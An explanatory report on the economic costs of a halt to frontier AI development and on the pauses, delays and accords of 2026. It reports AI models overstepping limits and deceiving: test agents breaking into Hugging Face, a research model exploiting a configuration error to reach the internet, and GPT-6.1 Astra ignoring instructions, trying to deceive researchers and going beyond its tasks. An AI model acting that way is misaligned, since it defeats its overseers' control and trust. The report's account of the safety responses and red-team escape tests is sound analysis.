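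Nvidia depends even more directly on expansion, because data centres already have the chips they need to run today's models at today's scale. NDTV cites estimates that Nvidia will earn $239 billion in profit on $410 billion of revenue in the year to January 2027. Cloud companies could still rent out their data centres, but Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have committed to spend almost $2.4 trillion on things such as leases and energy.

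Some workers might gain from a halt. Hatzius finds that, outside manufacturing, American industries where more firms use AI tend to have slower employment growth and higher unemployment. This doesn't prove that AI caused the difference. Even during a halt, wider use of existing models could continue to displace people.

Taiwan and South Korea would lose the most relative to the size of their economies. Globes' *ה-AI מזניק את אסיה, אך המרוויחות הגדולות עלולות לשלם את המחיר* reports a Bank of America estimate that exports of chips and computing products equal about 67% of GDP in Taiwan, 20% in South Korea and 5% in China. Income would fall by less than exports, since many of these products contain imported parts. *TIER lifts Taiwan 2026 growth forecast and flags AI bubble risks* (Chuang, 2026) reports that a Taiwanese institute expected growth of 10.38% in 2026 but called the AI boom a major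 uncertainty. South Korea's main share index had fallen 48% from its June peak by November, according to The Business Times' *Asia has less to fear from the AI correction*.

Shearing attributes more than half of China's growth in the second quarter of 2026 to AI, so China also has something to lose from a halt. Britain and the euro zone have gained much less so far, about 0.1–0.2% of GDP over a year. They would lose little current investment, but would have to wait longer for any benefits that better models might bring.

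The United States and China would have to agree to a halt, but Taiwan and South Korea would probably lose more from it relative to their size. That makes a deal easier for the United States and China, because they wouldn't bear those losses. It also gives Taiwan and South Korea good reason to demand compensation or oppose the agreement.

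## What companies and governments did in 2026 when slowing down had a price

Companies' conduct in 2026 is more direct evidence of whether they would accept the losses from a halt than estimates of those losses are. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed commercially useful work that year after test versions of their models got into other organisations' systems. Nobody halted the whole industry, but these smaller steps show what the two companies were willing to give up and what they kept selling.

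### OpenAI's pauses

In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. In this training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

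OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it paused training and evaluation of all its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India gives 20 September. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted between six days and about four weeks.

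OpenAI used the time to move training into environments without internet access, and had its strongest models try to break out of them (*Securing our frontier model training environment*). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research described other weaknesses from an earlier review and said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

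Customers could use ChatGPT throughout. OpenAI even launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, at about the time it announced the September pause.

### Products held back

OpenAI also cancelled a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model would have been much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), but in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers therefore waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra, and could buy the existing one in the meantime.

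OpenAI probably lost some sales by waiting to release GPT-6.1, but few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its authority, so releasing it might also have driven customers away. Waiting therefore served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interests.

OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September with its hacking abilities restricted. It had rated them "Critical", the first time it had given a model that rating. According to *Path to Astra* and Axios, only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI gave up some income from security firms but could sell the rest of the model. This weakens the argument that a product can't be separated from the capabilities that would trigger a halt, at least for hacking. But OpenAI had already trained the model, which a halt would have prevented.

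### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from the end of August, reports that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic kept selling its Claude models and released a new one, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after the post.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pre-training its next flagship model. Pre-training is the expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before training a more capable model, and had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities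 to safety and security work. Smaller experiments continued. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on security is unsatisfactory in January.

The November decision is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the others, because Anthropic had no defective product to withdraw and no breach to repair. It also cost Anthropic money, probably mainly by delaying sales of the new model. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) says the company has about $70 billion of computing commitments due within 12 months, or about $8 billion every six weeks if the bills fall evenly. Anthropic owes that money whether or not it trains the flagship, but it can use much of the capacity to serve customers.

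| Restraint | Duration | What continued | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, longer for one large run | Sales of existing models | Later improvements |
| OpenAI's September pause | Six days to four weeks | Sales and new releases | Later improvements; training now runs without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Two to seven weeks until a replacement | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Some sales of a better model |
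| GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions | From its September launch | Sales of everything else | Income from advanced security work |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks | Sales and other training | Later improvements |
| Anthropic's next flagship | At least six weeks, into January | Sales and smaller experiments | Later sales of the new model |

Anthropic could afford to wait partly because it had just sold shares to the public. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic received about $79.4 billion, slightly more than its computing bills for the next year. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day 17% above their offer price, while American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

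Amodei promised in a message that day not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He announced the flagship's delay eleven days later, so the strong first day of trading doesn't show how shareholders value an actual delay.

That pressure will probably grow. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and that both are its business partners and competitors. Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect the company to generate positive free cash flow over a full year until 2030. A six-week delay would hardly affect that date, but a halt of several years would change it.

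### Calls to slow down together

In July, before any of these pauses, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing this work. They did not ask for a pause, and signing did not commit their employers to anything.

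Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gave safety research "even an extra year or two" (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, quickly expressed support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace in a nine-hour span, even if it meant less growth.

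Altman also supported giving outside examiners deep access to models before launch. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had by then been working together on safety for several weeks.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was less enthusiastic, pointing to his own company's delay and implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in a November essay discussed in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He wrote that people would find it hard to keep control of a vastly superior intelligence and urged researchers to leave their "default path".

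By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a federal law, because voluntary promises would not bind everyone. He wanted it to require companies to assess risks before training and to give a regulator the power to ban a release. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. Such laws would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI, but they would also burden smaller competitors, and the two companies risk little by asking for them while the president of the United States opposes them.

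### Why investors expected little to change

Investors briefly took the September calls seriously. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks chip companies, fell more than 4%, and that shares in Micron, AMD and the data-centre companies Nebius and CoreWeave were down more than 6% at one point. The index was then 19% below its June peak but still about 60% above where it started the year, because it had doubled earlier. NDTV also cites rising interest rates and doubts about returns on AI spending, so the essay explains only part of the fall.

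The asset manager Invesco expected the slowdown to last perhaps a few weeks. It thought existing models were useful enough to support growth, and that developers would keep making their abilities cheaper by training smaller models on the output of larger ones. Invesco expected this to bring in more customers and increase demand for computing, even if the best models stopped improving. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, called the affair noise for similar reasons and still expected about $5 trillion of AI investment in the coming years.

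Invesco also doubted that the companies were serious about slowing down. Anthropic had not changed its plan to spend nearly $520 billion on infrastructure. In its November filing, it put that spending at about $895 billion, 72% more. The two figures may not cover the same contracts, but they suggest that Anthropic was preparing for much more computing while its chief executive asked for time.

The modest market reaction is weak evidence that a halt would be cheap. Some investors thought a slowdown would leave the business of running existing models intact, and others didn't believe it would happen. A binding halt would remove that disbelief. Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the investment company Ameriprise, told Bloomberg that slower development would probably reduce capital spending and "reset the profit expectations for the entire ecosystem".

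### Washington and Beijing

Neither government took up Amodei's proposal. President Trump said "the only one that is happy about it is China". A few days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rejected it, complaining of "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". Trump had made AI central to his economic plans, and he later said he would oppose rules that destroyed its potential. But his first objection was about rivalry with China rather than lost income.

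At the end of September, the White House obtained a voluntary accord rather than a law, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX taking part. On 3 December, officials and companies agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce internal controls.
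- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

None of these steps requires a company to train or sell less. They could still help a later halt, since auditors who already know a company's systems might more easily check whether it is following a limit on training.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the United States called the technology "super intelligence" and promised another exchange by November, while China promised one in November.

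Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI on 19 November in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It isn't clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

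The military promise would sacrifice almost no civilian value, because it leaves companies free to develop and sell AI. Bessent said it would not affect competition between the two countries. Days before the summit, Washington had tightened its limits on advanced chips. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump said on his return that the two countries could work on safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

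### Two explanations of the companies' restraint

One explanation is that companies will accept restraint if it also binds their rivals. The employees' letter, Amodei's request for legislation and how quickly competitors endorsed his September essay all support this. American chemical producers similarly backed a ban that protected their export markets.

A more sceptical explanation is that companies stopped only when the pause was short, covered a small part of their business, or affected something they couldn't safely sell. This explains almost everything OpenAI did. Anthropic's November delay doesn't meet the last condition, because the company had not yet trained the model, but the delay is short and Anthropic's products remain on sale.

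These explanations could both be right about 2026 and still have different implications for a long halt. Suppose, with invented figures, that each week of delay costs a company $1 billion in postponed sales and $2 billion in customers lost to rivals. Pausing alone for six weeks would cost it $18 billion. If every company paused, the cost would fall to $6 billion, so the company has good reason to ask for a common rule. But a three-year halt would cost it $156 billion even if its rivals stopped too. If competition accounted for nine-tenths of the weekly loss instead of two-thirds, the shared three-year halt would still cost about $47 billion, more than twice the cost of pausing alone for six weeks.

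If rivalry is the main obstacle, companies would probably support a long, binding halt once it covers China and every large developer. They would lobby for strict inspection and a common restart date, and would withdraw their support if an important competitor stayed out. If lost income matters more, their support would probably fall as the halt gets longer, even if everyone joins and complies. They would ask for a limit high enough to allow their own next model, exceptions for valuable uses, and an early review.

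The evidence from 2026 suggests that several companies would accept a shared slowdown of a few months, and perhaps one of the year or two that Amodei mentioned. It gives little reason to expect them to support one lasting decades, as MIRI has in mind. Anthropic's growing commitments to buy computing are stronger evidence against such support than its essays are for it, because the company will owe the money whatever its executives believe.

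Anthropic's decision in January could provide a better test. If Anthropic extends the delay while OpenAI keeps training, that would show that a company can accept a larger loss without protection from rivals. If it starts on time because the new safeguards work, both explanations would remain plausible. A law that delayed a model its developer already considered safe and ready to sell would be more informative, because the companies would have to choose between a common rule and income they expected.
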